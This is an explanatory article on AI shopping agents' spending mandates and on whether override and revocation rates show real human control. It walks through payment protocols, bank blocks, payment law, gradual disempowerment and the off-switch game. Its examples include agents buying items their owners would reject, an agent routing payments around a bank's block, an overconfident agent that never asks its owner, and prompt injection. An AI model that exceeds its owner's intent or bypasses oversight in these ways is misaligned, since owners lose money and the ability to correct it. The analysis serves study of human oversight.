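# Revocation and override rates of AI spending mandates as evidence of human control

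## What is an AI spending mandate, and why would anyone count how often it is revoked?

An AI spending mandate is a standing authority that a person or firm (the owner) grants in advance to an AI agent to spend the owner's money within stated limits. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can carry out tasks such as comparing prices and completing a checkout. Owners can overrule a single purchase, tighten the limits or withdraw the authority altogether, and these decisions leave records that somebody could count. The reason to count them is that some AI researchers worry people will gradually hand over economic decisions until they can no longer take them back.

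### One household's mandate

Suppose a man authorises an agent to keep his household stocked with supplies such as cleaning products and paper goods. The agent may spend up to $60 a week, at three shops he has named, for 90 days. Each of these is a cap, a limit on amount, time, merchant or category that the system enforces without anyone having to decide again.

*When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, an opinion piece by the Indian policy analyst Sakhuja, describes nearly the same arrangement with a ceiling of ₹3,000 a week, and explains how it differs from the automatic debit that pays for a streaming subscription. The debit moves a known sum at a known time, while the shopping agent works out when the household needs something, picks the seller and judges whether the purchase fits what the owner asked for. The agent can therefore make mistakes while staying within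 every limit.

In the first week the agent buys toilet paper and dishwasher tablets for $34. The owner reads the notice on his phone and lets the order stand. (Had he never opened the notice, the shop's records would look exactly the same.)

In the third week it orders a ten-litre drum of detergent for $41. The order is within all the caps, but the owner has nowhere to put the drum, so he cancels the order. His cancellation is an override, a human decision that blocks, changes or reverses one action while the mandate stays in force. The order was a divergence, an action that the owner would reject if he examined it, as he did here.

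A week later the agent has already spent $43 and tries to place another order for $25. The payment system declines it because the total would pass $60. This is not an override, because no person decided anything that day. In a real test around Black Friday 2026, the advertising group Dentsu gave two agents a credit card with a price cap for each type of product, and they placed 22 orders. According to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*, the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu's staff had to clear them by hand. Counting those four as overrides would be a mistake, because the staff stepped in to let the agents proceed rather than to stop them.

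In week five the owner lowers the weekly cap to $40. This is his decision too, but it changes the terms for every later purchase and cancels none, so it should be recorded separately. In each of weeks six, seven and eight, the agent buys a $9 air freshener he dislikes, and he doesn't notice. On day 58 he reads his card statement and withdraws the whole mandate. That is a revocation. If he had done nothing, the mandate would have expired on day 90 without any decision by him. A data set that counted expired mandates as revoked would make owners look much more watchful than they are.

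Say the agent had placed 20 orders by day 58, all of which he could have cancelled. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the occasions on which an override was possible:

override rate = 1 / 20 = 5%

If he opened the notices for only eight of the orders, and one counts only those, the rate becomes 1/8, or 12.5%. The behaviour is identical, so an override rate without its denominator is close to meaningless. The catch rate is a different quantity, the share of divergent actions that the owner stops or reverses. Four orders were divergent (the drum and three air fresheners) and he stopped one:

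catch rate = 1 / 4 = 25%

Order records are enough to calculate the 5%, but calculating the 25% requires finding out what the owner would have thought of purchases he never looked at.

Override latency, the time until a stop takes effect, can also be defined in more than one way, because it can be measured from the agent's divergent action or from the owner's decision to stop it. Suppose the agent ordered the drum at nine in the morning, the owner pressed "cancel" at three, and the shop confirmed two minutes later. The latency is about six hours from the order and two minutes from the owner's decision. The first figure depends mostly on how soon he noticed the order, and the second on how fast the systems processed the cancellation.

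### How far agents spend money in late 2026

Until recently this household was hypothetical. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) cites a late 2025 article in which the research firm Forrester said that agents could not yet start and complete payments without a human step. Agents searched and filtered products, but people still bought them. That began to change in September 2026, when Meta introduced Muse, a personal assistant that uses a shop's own web pages to check out for its user.

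Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees orders across a large network of merchants, attributes 53% of the agent-placed orders of 23–29 November to Muse, 19% to xAI's Grok, 18% to OpenAI's ChatGPT and 6% to an assistant called Instinct (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in November, agents use Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup cards when cardholders enable it, while JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that receive card details from its customers. OpenAI has its own wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which it is offering first to American subscribers to its Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

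The Journal reported that agents made only a small number of consumer card transactions, and figures published since then support this. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times article which reported that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the payment processor Stripe's digital wallet, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same shopping weekend in 2025, which would put the agents' share at around 0.05%. This is a rough estimate, because the two sums come from different years and Link carries only some of the agent purchases that Stripe handles. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).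 Agent orders are growing very fast from this base. Forter counted 197 times as many in the Black Friday week as in the 2025 peak season, but did not say what share of all orders they made up.

Other figures are much larger. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that the software company Salesforce predicted AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of that week's online sales. Such figures include any purchase in which AI played some part, even if the shopper only asked a chatbot for ideas and then paid in the usual way.

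Counts of payments can also mislead because very small payments can dominate them. According to CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, the data firm Allium recorded 68.3 million payments by agents on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, totaling $3.7 million, or about five cents each. Adding those payments to household orders in the denominator would presumably reduce the override rate to almost nothing, however often households intervened.

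Much of the consumer buying happens without a mandate in the strict sense, because the owner approves each purchase. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, the plan included spending caps and merchant restrictions that users would set, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The wallet that OpenAI released in November instead asks for a face or fingerprint scan every time, much as Muse does, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that rules on amount, product category and period are to come later. A user who declines at that screen has turned down a proposal rather than overruled an agent that already had authority to buy.

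Walmart's approach is closer to the household example. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* describes Walmart profiles in which the customer approves every purchase by default but may let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Instinct's users can give it a budget in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar. Both arrangements are spending mandates, or close to it, but no public count of how often users revoke them has turned up.

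Owners would have reason to overrule their agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that in the autumn Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. A laptop is harder to choose than toilet paper, so the failure rate for household goods may be lower. Some payment executives told the Journal that agents' purchases are already returned more often than those people make themselves. A return is one way to reverse an agent's action, so this may be an early sign of overrides, though the executives gave no figure.

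### The dispute behind the count

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this worry most fully. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The main reason, it argues, is that these systems have never been able to run without human labour and thought, so each has had to keep people reasonably well served. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' need to serve them weaken together.

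Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight of its AI systems will decide more slowly and at higher cost than a rival that loosens it, and may lose its market to that rival. Close oversight may fail anyway, because the activity becomes too fast, large and complex for people to follow. The economy as a whole can drift away from what people want even if every agent does what its owner asked. In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich while their say in economic decisions shrinks.

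Consumer spending, including small purchases like detergent, makes up around 70% of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues regard these ordinary choices as most of what keeps production directed at what people want. They call for measuring "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", among other things. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

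The paper doesn't discuss overrides of spending mandates, so a prediction has to be inferred from the mechanism it describes. If the paper is right, overrides should become rarer as delegation spreads, even where agents keep making purchases that owners would reject. This should appear first in firms, because reviewing each order takes money and time, and competition would push them to cut reviews whether or not the agents had proved reliable. Spending caps would gradually rise. Revocation would also become rare, because a company that has let its human buyers go has nobody to take the work back. An owner who did dismiss an agent would appoint another. A falling catch rate while divergence holds steady or grows would support this prediction.

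In a stronger form of the argument, the drift happens in the system as a whole, so a healthy override rate in one household offers little reassurance. A man could catch every unwanted air freshener and still have less and less influence on what gets made and sold.

On the opposing view, delegation is ordinary automation as long as owners can revoke it and do so when they need to. PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026) describes the buyer as a "policy-setter upstream" who decides once which goods to reorder and below what price, instead of deciding again every week. On this view, a well-chosen rule should need few overrides, so a low number is no cause for alarm.

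This side has less scholarly support. The closest is *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), in which a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios. He objects that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes things worse. The people in them don't notice, object or organise, which he thinks fits poorly with the history of technology. Jedlička doesn't defend shopping agents, and he expects serious social conflict over AI, so his paper can't be cited as support for the view that automation is harmless. But his objection also applies to mandates. If people push back when a technology goes wrong, revocation and override records should show it.

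Under the benign reading, overrides should jump after a run of bad orders or a software update that changes what the agent buys, then fall once the agent improves or the owner narrows its limits. New mandates should need more correction than old ones, and expensive purchases should get more scrutiny than cheap ones. An owner who revokes a mandate should be able to do his own shopping the following week without much difficulty.

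A low rate by itself fits both accounts, since contented owners and inattentive ones both rarely intervene. The accounts predict different rates after something has gone wrong. If agents start making more purchases that their owners would reject and overrides don't rise, that favours Kulveit and colleagues. A prompt rise would favour the other side, though Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's owners still know how to shop, and that their argument concerns a time when the people who used to do the buying have moved on. Stripe's chief economist was still calling agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" in December 2026.

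## How does an owner cap, pause or revoke an agent's authority to spend?

When the household owner withdrew his agent's mandate on day 58, the decision had an effect only if some system then refused the agent's next payment. Which system that is depends on how he granted the authority. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public standard that Google created, the companies receiving a payment request don't have to check whether the owner has withdrawn the mandate, and his authority mostly ends by expiring. Card networks and blockchain wallets can refuse a withdrawn credential. Under American law, an owner who tells only his agent to stop may still have to pay for what it does next.

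### How an AP2 mandate works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The protocol is meant to prove to shops and payment companies that a person authorised what an agent is buying. A "mandate" in AP2 is a digitally signed document, which is narrower than a spending mandate in the general sense. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies. Each is "open" while it contains only the owner's conditions and "closed" once it refers to a specific purchase.

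One example in the AP2 documentation is an owner who wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100. He won't be there when it happens, so the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates, with the acceptable shoes and shops in one and the maximum price in the other.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls rather than a language model, shows him these terms. He confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
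3. Some days later the price falls. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. These include a hash of the shop's statement (a short code that would change if anyone altered the statement) and a hash linking them to the open mandates.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other company that supplies the owner's payment details. If they pass its checks, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
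6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against the cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout, and both return signed receipts to the agent.

If the owner is present at the checkout, he signs the closed mandates himself and there is no need for open ones.

AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker because they think it is infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere hijacks an agent by giving it new instructions. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, requires the checks to run in deterministic code even when a language model handles the rest of a company's part in the sale.

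The owner caps spending through constraints in the open mandates. The shop checks that the merchant and products are permitted. The credential provider, and the card network where one is involved, check constraints on the amount, the payee, the payment method, the date and how often the agent may pay. If a constraint's type is unfamiliar, the check fails, and the shop or credential provider can ask the owner to approve the purchase in person.

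The household's mandate of $60 a week for 90 days doesn't fit this scheme well. AP2's budget constraint sets one total for everything the agent spends under a payment mandate, and a separate constraint can limit the agent to, for example, one payment a week. Neither provides a $60 allowance that resets every Monday and can be divided among several orders. The owner could sign a new $60 mandate each week, thirteen in all, or his agent's provider could define a new constraint, which the protocol permits. A list of acceptable products would have excluded the ten-litre drum of detergent, but such a list currently works only for a single checkout, and the owner would have to know in advance what the household would need.

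### Changing one's mind under AP2

Suppose the owner buys the shoes himself in a local shop and now wants to cancel the open mandates. Version 0.2 defines no message for telling online shops or his credential provider to stop accepting them. The verification rules in the AP2 documentation include no step for checking whether an owner has withdrawn a mandate, and none of the four standard error codes means "revoked".

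The documentation recommends that the shopping agent provide some way to manage active mandates. It also provides for limits on how long mandates last and for notices to the user. If a separate company runs the screen on which the user signed, the specification does not cover managing mandates from that screen. The user's request to stop therefore goes to the agent, which is the only participant the designers expect to be compromised eventually.

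A careful provider can reduce this problem by keeping the agent's signing key behind ordinary software that refuses to sign anything more once the owner presses "cancel". But the shops and the credential provider would still accept the old mandate from anyone who got hold of the key. AP2 also allows a mandate to carry any field that its underlying credential format defines, including an optional status field that an issuer can use to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Nobody has to fill in or check this field. Enforcing a budget already requires someone to keep a running total of the agent's purchases, so a check for withdrawn mandates probably wouldn't be hard to add.

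In the meantime, the main protection is expiry. AP2 recommends setting it to the shortest time in which the agent can complete its task, and the sample open mandates last one hour. That may be enough for buying concert tickets as they go on sale, but the shoes could take weeks to get cheaper. Elsewhere the documentation calls mandates "long-lived" and gives an example of twelve monthly payments. An owner who signed that mandate and regretted it in the second month would have to rely on the agent not to make the remaining payments, unless he blocked the card.

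Lowering a cap has the same weakness, because the owner can sign a new mandate for $40, but the earlier $60 one remains valid until it expires or the agent discards it. AP2 also has no paused state for mandates. Once a payment has gone through, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol has no procedure for recalling the money. The owner has to ask the shop to cancel the order or accept a return, or dispute the charge.

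This makes the revocation rate for AP2 mandates hard to interpret, because it depends on how long each mandate lasts. If the household owner had signed one 90-day mandate and cancelled it on day 58, he would have revoked one mandate out of one. If he had signed a new mandate every week, he would have been on his ninth, and the rate would be 1/9, or 11%. With daily mandates it would be 1/58, or less than 2%, though his behaviour and attitude to the agent would be the same in all three cases.

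An owner might also decline to sign the next mandate. The old one then expires without a revocation to count, and it looks the same as one the owner forgot to renew. It would be better to count the whole arrangement between an owner and an agent as one case, however many documents it involves, and to record separately when the owner sees a renewal request and declines it.

### Card tokens and blockchain permissions

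Visa and Mastercard give agents tokens, substitute numbers that hide the card's real number, as Apple Pay does. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that these tokens also carry information about what the consumer wants to buy, the limit on the purchase amount and whether the agent is trusted. The bank that issued the card or the wallet that requested the token can suspend or delete an ordinary token of this kind, usually because the cardholder asked in an app. The network checks the token at each payment request and refuses the payment if the token is no longer active.

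If agent tokens inherit these controls, which seems likely, the network will enforce the owner's stop even if the agent doesn't obey it. He could also pause the agent's spending by suspending its token, and still use the card himself. Somebody who has typed his card number straight into an agent would have to lock or replace the card, which also stops his own purchases. In either case, a charge the bank has already approved stands until the shop cancels or refunds it or the cardholder disputes it.

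For some purchases, Stripe's Link wallet creates a virtual card for exactly the purchase amount, then charges the owner's real card just after the transaction. Each virtual card works for only one purchase, so to stop future purchases the owner has to withdraw the agent's access to the wallet. Some merchants told the Journal that these temporary cards make returns harder to process, which also makes an agent's order harder to reverse.

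American Express announced its own tools for agents in April 2026. The company says one of them, Intent Intelligence, captures what the cardholder meant to buy, which it can use when authorising a payment or settling a dispute. Other tools verify agents before they can transact and let cardholders register their cards for agent purchases. eCommerceNews Australia reported that some of the services were still in development and that only selected developers would get access.

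Intent Intelligence preserves evidence of what the owner wanted, but that evidence doesn't let him withdraw his permission. According to CardRates, American Express will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. A successful claim would be unusually good evidence that a purchase diverged from the owner's instruction, since somebody would have compared the two. Claims would only cover errors that customers noticed and reported.

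Blockchain wallets can enforce a revocation more directly. Coinbase's spend permissions work with a smart wallet, an account whose rules are a program on the blockchain. The owner signs a permission that names the spender (such as the agent's address), the currency, an allowance, how often the allowance resets, and start and end dates. A weekly cap of $60 for 90 days fits this format. Whenever the agent tries to draw money, a blockchain contract checks that the owner has approved the permission and hasn't revoked it, that the current date falls within its start and end dates, and that enough of the week's allowance remains.

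The owner revokes the permission by sending a transaction to that contract. The spender can also give up the permission. Once the blockchain has recorded the revocation, any further attempt to withdraw money fails, whatever the agent does. If the agent's withdrawal and the owner's revocation arrive at nearly the same moment, the outcome depends on which the blockchain processes first. No card issuer can reverse a completed withdrawal, so the owner can only ask the recipient to return the money. There is no pause function, but the owner can revoke the permission and sign a new one later.

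The cap is also cruder than the ones in AP2. The permission limits how much money reaches the agent's address and when, but by itself it doesn't restrict which shops the agent pays or what it buys. An owner who wants those limits needs a second control, such as an AP2 mandate, which can also authorise payments in digital currency.

Revocations through a blockchain contract leave a public record, while banks and card networks hold the records of those made through a card token. Even with access to all these records, the two revocation rates would be difficult to compare, because a card token can outlast dozens of AP2 mandates, and the owner of a spend permission may rely on its weekly limit instead of revoking it.

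### Why notice to the bank matters

An owner who tells an agent to stop may not have revoked its authority for the purposes of a dispute with his bank. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats this area of American law as largely settled. Someone who gives his credentials to a third party, whether a person or an AI, is responsible for the payments that follow, unless he notified the financial institution that he had revoked the authority or the institution breached its own security procedures.

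The details depend on how the money moves. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E govern electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. If a consumer gives an agent his credentials, the agent's transfers count as authorised even if they go beyond what he intended. So if the household agent had paid for the drum of detergent with a debit card, the owner couldn't recover the $41 from his bank merely because he hadn't wanted a drum.

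The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority roughly means that the owner's conduct gave others good reason to believe the agent could act for him. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder may dispute a charge for goods that he didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, so he has more grounds for dispute than a debit card user. In practice the merchant bears the loss in such cases. The firm expects some buyers who dislike an agent's choice to claim a delivery problem, so a rise in disputes wouldn't necessarily mean that agents were making more mistakes.

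Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. A company that dismisses its purchasing agent but leaves the agent's access codes active therefore takes a considerable risk, because it may be bound by orders sent with those codes.

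Suppose the household owner pressed "cancel" in the agent's app on day 58, but a fault let the agent place another order with his debit card on day 59. On his screen, cancelling in the app looks the same as revoking the authority with the bank. But if he hadn't told the bank, it could treat the payment as authorised, and he would have to pursue the agent's provider instead. If he had notified the bank on day 58, the payment would most likely count as unauthorised.

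Claims against the provider are less certain. No statute settles what happens when an agent follows every stated preference but does something its owner would obviously reject, so courts would have to decide on the facts of each case. The law firm Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with a one-hour layover, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck his bags. Goodwin advises providers to limit their risk by making it easy to narrow or withdraw an agent's authority and by applying the change before the next transaction, but this is not a legal duty.

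Banks have begun to cover agents in their customer contracts. Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, treat every transaction that a customer's agent initiates as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor the agent, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use the online service, as Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* explains. From January 1, 2027, JPMorgan's retail bank, Chase, will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave it access. Such terms may not fully apply after a customer has given notice, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it.

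Notifying the bank only helps if the bank can act on the notice. The bank's systems can't distinguish an agent that logs in with the customer's password from the customer. The agent has the same permissions, and its activity isn't recorded separately. National Law Review therefore recommends that bank staff ask for the agent's name and provider, and that banks be able to replace the customer's credentials and reset the list of registered devices on request. Until a bank can do this, changing the password is probably the customer's most reliable way to revoke access.

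### Stops that the owner didn't make

JPMorgan has stopped many agents from acting through two blocks, but these are little evidence of how well its customers control their own agents. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that outside agents could not act inside customers' accounts. *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that they may still read some data, such as balances, through approved intermediaries, but can't send money or pay bills. A Wall Street Journal story of November 13, summarised by PYMNTS, revealed the other block, which covers agents' card purchases.

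In both cases the customer had given the agent permission and the bank refused to honour it. This is nearly the opposite of an override by the owner, because the bank overruled both him and his agent. Nobody revoked the mandate, and it would work again if the bank changed its policy. If the agent keeps failing, the owner may eventually cancel the mandate because it has become useless, and this would be recorded as a revocation even though he had no complaint about the agent.

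Other institutions set different limits. Citigroup accepts agents' card purchases but doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or transact within its digital banking platforms. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. National Law Review puts the number of attempts at 10 to 20 a week, and IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes Schwab's chief executive as putting it in the "tens and twenties". This is one of the few published counts of agents being stopped, but it records blocks by the broker rather than the account owner. One agent could account for several attempts, and nobody has published how many attempts succeeded.

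Banks impose these blocks partly over fraud and security concerns, but also because they worry that agents will move customers' savings from accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank might therefore block a transfer that the owner wants.

Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse since September, and in November United Airlines announced it would block personal AI assistants from booking tickets through its systems. A household agent that is refused may buy from another seller, so a refusal can change the purchase but doesn't end the mandate.

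The blocks can also fail. Executives at several large banks told the Journal that agents are difficult or even impossible to recognise and shut out. Stripe's one-time virtual cards also work for customers with Chase cards, because the shop charges the virtual card and the bank then receives an ordinary charge from Stripe. A Chase customer's agent could fail at one checkout because of JPMorgan's policy and then pay through Link at the next, without any decision by the customer in between.

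## What can a low override rate mean?

The Chase customer whose agent switched to Link made no decision, so his override rate is zero. It would also be zero for an owner who read every notice and liked every order. There are at least four reasons why owners might rarely overrule an agent:

- The agent buys what they want.
- They don't look at what it buys.
- They notice an unwanted order too late to stop it, or stopping it costs too much money or effort.
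- The agent's provider knows that they could revoke the mandate and takes care not to give them a reason.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they imply different degrees of control. An owner has real influence if his threat to leave keeps the provider careful, even if he hardly ever uses it, but he has very little if he notices every bad order and can't stop any of them.

### Two agents with the same override rate

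If every occasion is an order that the owner could have stopped, the override rate breaks down as follows:

override rate = divergence rate × catch rate + mistaken overrides

The divergence rate is the share of orders that the owner would reject if he examined them. A mistaken override stops an order that he would have accepted if he had examined it, perhaps because he didn't recognise the shop's name. Mistaken overrides are expressed here as a share of all orders. In the household example, 4 of the 20 orders were divergent and there were no mistaken overrides, so the override rate was 20% × 25% = 5%.

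Now compare two groups of owners whose agents each place 10,000 orders. Nobody makes a mistaken override.

| | Reliable agent, watchful owners | Unreliable agent, inattentive owners |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence rate | 1% | 19% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 5% |
| Divergent orders | 100 | 1,900 |
| Orders stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Unwanted orders that go through | 5 | 1,805 |
| Override rate | 0.95% | 0.95% |

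The inattentive owners get 361 times as many unwanted purchases as the attentive ones, but a count of overrides can't distinguish the two groups. The 0.95% override rate shows only that at least 0.95% of orders were divergent, since owners can't catch more divergent orders than there were.

Mistaken overrides remove even this minimum. Suppose the watchful owners also cancel 1% of the 9,900 orders they would have been happy with. That adds 99 overrides to the 95 justified ones. The rate roughly doubles to 1.94%, and more than half of the overrides are mistakes. This matters more with a better agent, because there are fewer bad orders to catch and more good ones to cancel by mistake.

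Trends in the override rate are ambiguous too. The rate would halve either if the unreliable agent improved until only 9.5% of its orders were divergent, or if it stayed as bad as before and owners caught 2.5% of its errors instead of 5%. The benign view implies the first kind of decline, and the gradual-disempowerment argument implies the second. Experiments that measure catch rates directly can help distinguish them.

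### When checking costs more than it saves

Owners who don't look aren't necessarily careless. Let *p* be the probability that an order is a mistake, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. If the owner would certainly spot the mistake and could reverse it for free, checking saves him *pL* on average, so he should check only if

*pL* > *c*

Suppose one order in 20 is unwanted, and checking an order takes two minutes that the owner values at 50 cents. If he would lose the whole price of an unwanted order, checking a $9 air freshener saves him 0.05 × $9 = $0.45 on average, so he is 5 cents better off not checking. Checking the $41 drum of detergent saves him $2.05 on average, which is worth the two minutes.

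An owner who follows this rule never checks the air fresheners, so his override rate for them is zero, and one in 20 will be unwanted for as long as the mandate lasts. He loses little and could start checking at any time, but *L* includes only his own loss. Across a million such orders, owners pay $450,000 for air fresheners they don't want, and the manufacturers receive the same signal as if the owners had wanted them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this sort of drift, which can happen even if no owner makes an error of judgement.

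A low override rate may mean that the owner relies on another form of control, such as a spending cap. A tight cap limits how much a single mistake can cost, so the owner has less reason to check each order and may override fewer of them.

The rule can lead to too little checking, though, because it is applied to each order separately. The household's agent bought the same unwanted $9 air freshener three weeks in a row. If catching the first one would have prevented the other two, it would have saved $27, and a 5% chance of saving $27 is worth $1.35.

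Mistakes may also come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) used records of coding agents to test whether earlier errors help predict later ones. They labelled errors in 163 sessions, fitted models to some of the sessions and tested the predictions on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. Models that used previous errors predicted better than otherwise similar models that ignored them. A second data set, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, gave the same result. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the results for coding may not apply to shopping. If purchases do behave similarly, *p* rises after a bad order, so an owner may then have good reason to watch his agent even if he had good reason not to before.

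They also built a model in which a supervisor decides when to take over from an AI and when to hand control back, with a cost for each handover. In simulations, permanent human control gave the best final quality at the highest operating cost, and leaving the AI alone gave the worst quality at the lowest cost. The policy the model learned fell between the two. So a sensible supervisor would sometimes choose not to intervene, and how often depends on costs that a count of interventions doesn't include.

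### Noticing without being able to stop

The simulated supervisor learns of each incident promptly. Yan and colleagues point out that if he learned of them late, incidents could accumulate before he took over. The household owner did learn late, finding out about the air fresheners from a card statement.

An owner who notices an unwanted purchase after it is made may not be able to recover the full price. If returning a $9 air freshener costs $6 in postage, he gets back at most $3, and a 5% chance of recovering $3 is worth 15 cents. He may therefore see every unwanted air freshener and keep it, and the records would not distinguish him from an owner who never opened the notices.

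*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility among the task characteristics that should determine how people delegate. Verifiability is how easily someone can tell whether the work was done well. A toilet paper order scores high on both, since anyone can recognise the right product and most shops take back an unopened pack. A non-refundable flight is easy to verify but may be impossible to reverse. The paper recommends tighter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. It also raises the problem of how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. A firm's buyer who supervises 50 agents might be able to stop any one order in time, but not all the bad ones.

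The override rate can even rise when owners lose the ability to act, because its denominator includes only the decisions they could still override. Suppose owners can cancel any of 100 orders and cancel four, a rate of 4%. The shop then shortens its cancellation period from a day to ten minutes. Now only 20 orders are still open when the owners read the notices, and they cancel one, a rate of 5%. Anyone who reports the rate should therefore include the share of orders that owners could still have stopped.

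### The off-switch game

Besides whether the owner should bother to look, we can ask when an agent trying to serve him should give him the chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human who can switch it off.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows whether *U* is positive, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. E[ ] stands for the expected value, the average over these possibilities weighted by their probabilities. The robot has three options:

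- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*U*].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm.

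An agent considering a bulk order of detergent might put an 80% probability on a net gain of $10 for the owner, and 20% on his having nowhere to store it and losing $20. Ordering at once is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $4. Asking the owner first is worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8. The $4 difference is the 20% chance of a mistake times its $20 cost, which is *pL* again. The off-switch game has no cost of checking, but asking is still clearly better if one adds 50 cents for the owner's time.

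This changes when the owner makes errors. Suppose he gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $8 − $12*e*. If he is wrong more than a third of the time, that is less than the $4 from ordering at once.

The agent's confidence matters at least as much. If it is 99% sure that the order is good, ordering at once is worth $9.70 and waiting is worth $9.90 − $10.10*e*. An owner who errs even 2% of the time is then too unreliable to be worth asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because what it should do is fairly clear and the child can't judge whether it is doing it.

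The human in the paper makes more errors when little is at stake. He or she lets an action go ahead with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)). When β is close to zero the human is almost always right, and when it is very large the decision is close to a coin toss. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

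Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action. *C* is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those reversals were random. Waiting is the better choice if the robot is uncertain enough, and the human responsive enough, for the first term to exceed this loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both the normal distribution and this pattern of errors as unrealistic in most cases. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

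An off switch can be valuable even if the human rarely presses it. If each decision by a firm's agent has a 1% chance of being a $5,000 mistake, being able to stop the agent is worth an average of $50 per decision, even though the firm does so only about once in a hundred decisions.

The game also shows how an agent's design can determine the override rate. Suppose an agent plans 100 orders and asks its owner about the ten it is unsure of, and the owner rejects three. The override rate is 30% of the orders the owner saw but only 3% of all orders. An overconfident agent would ask about none, so an owner who could act only when asked would never override it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such an agent will be hard to correct.

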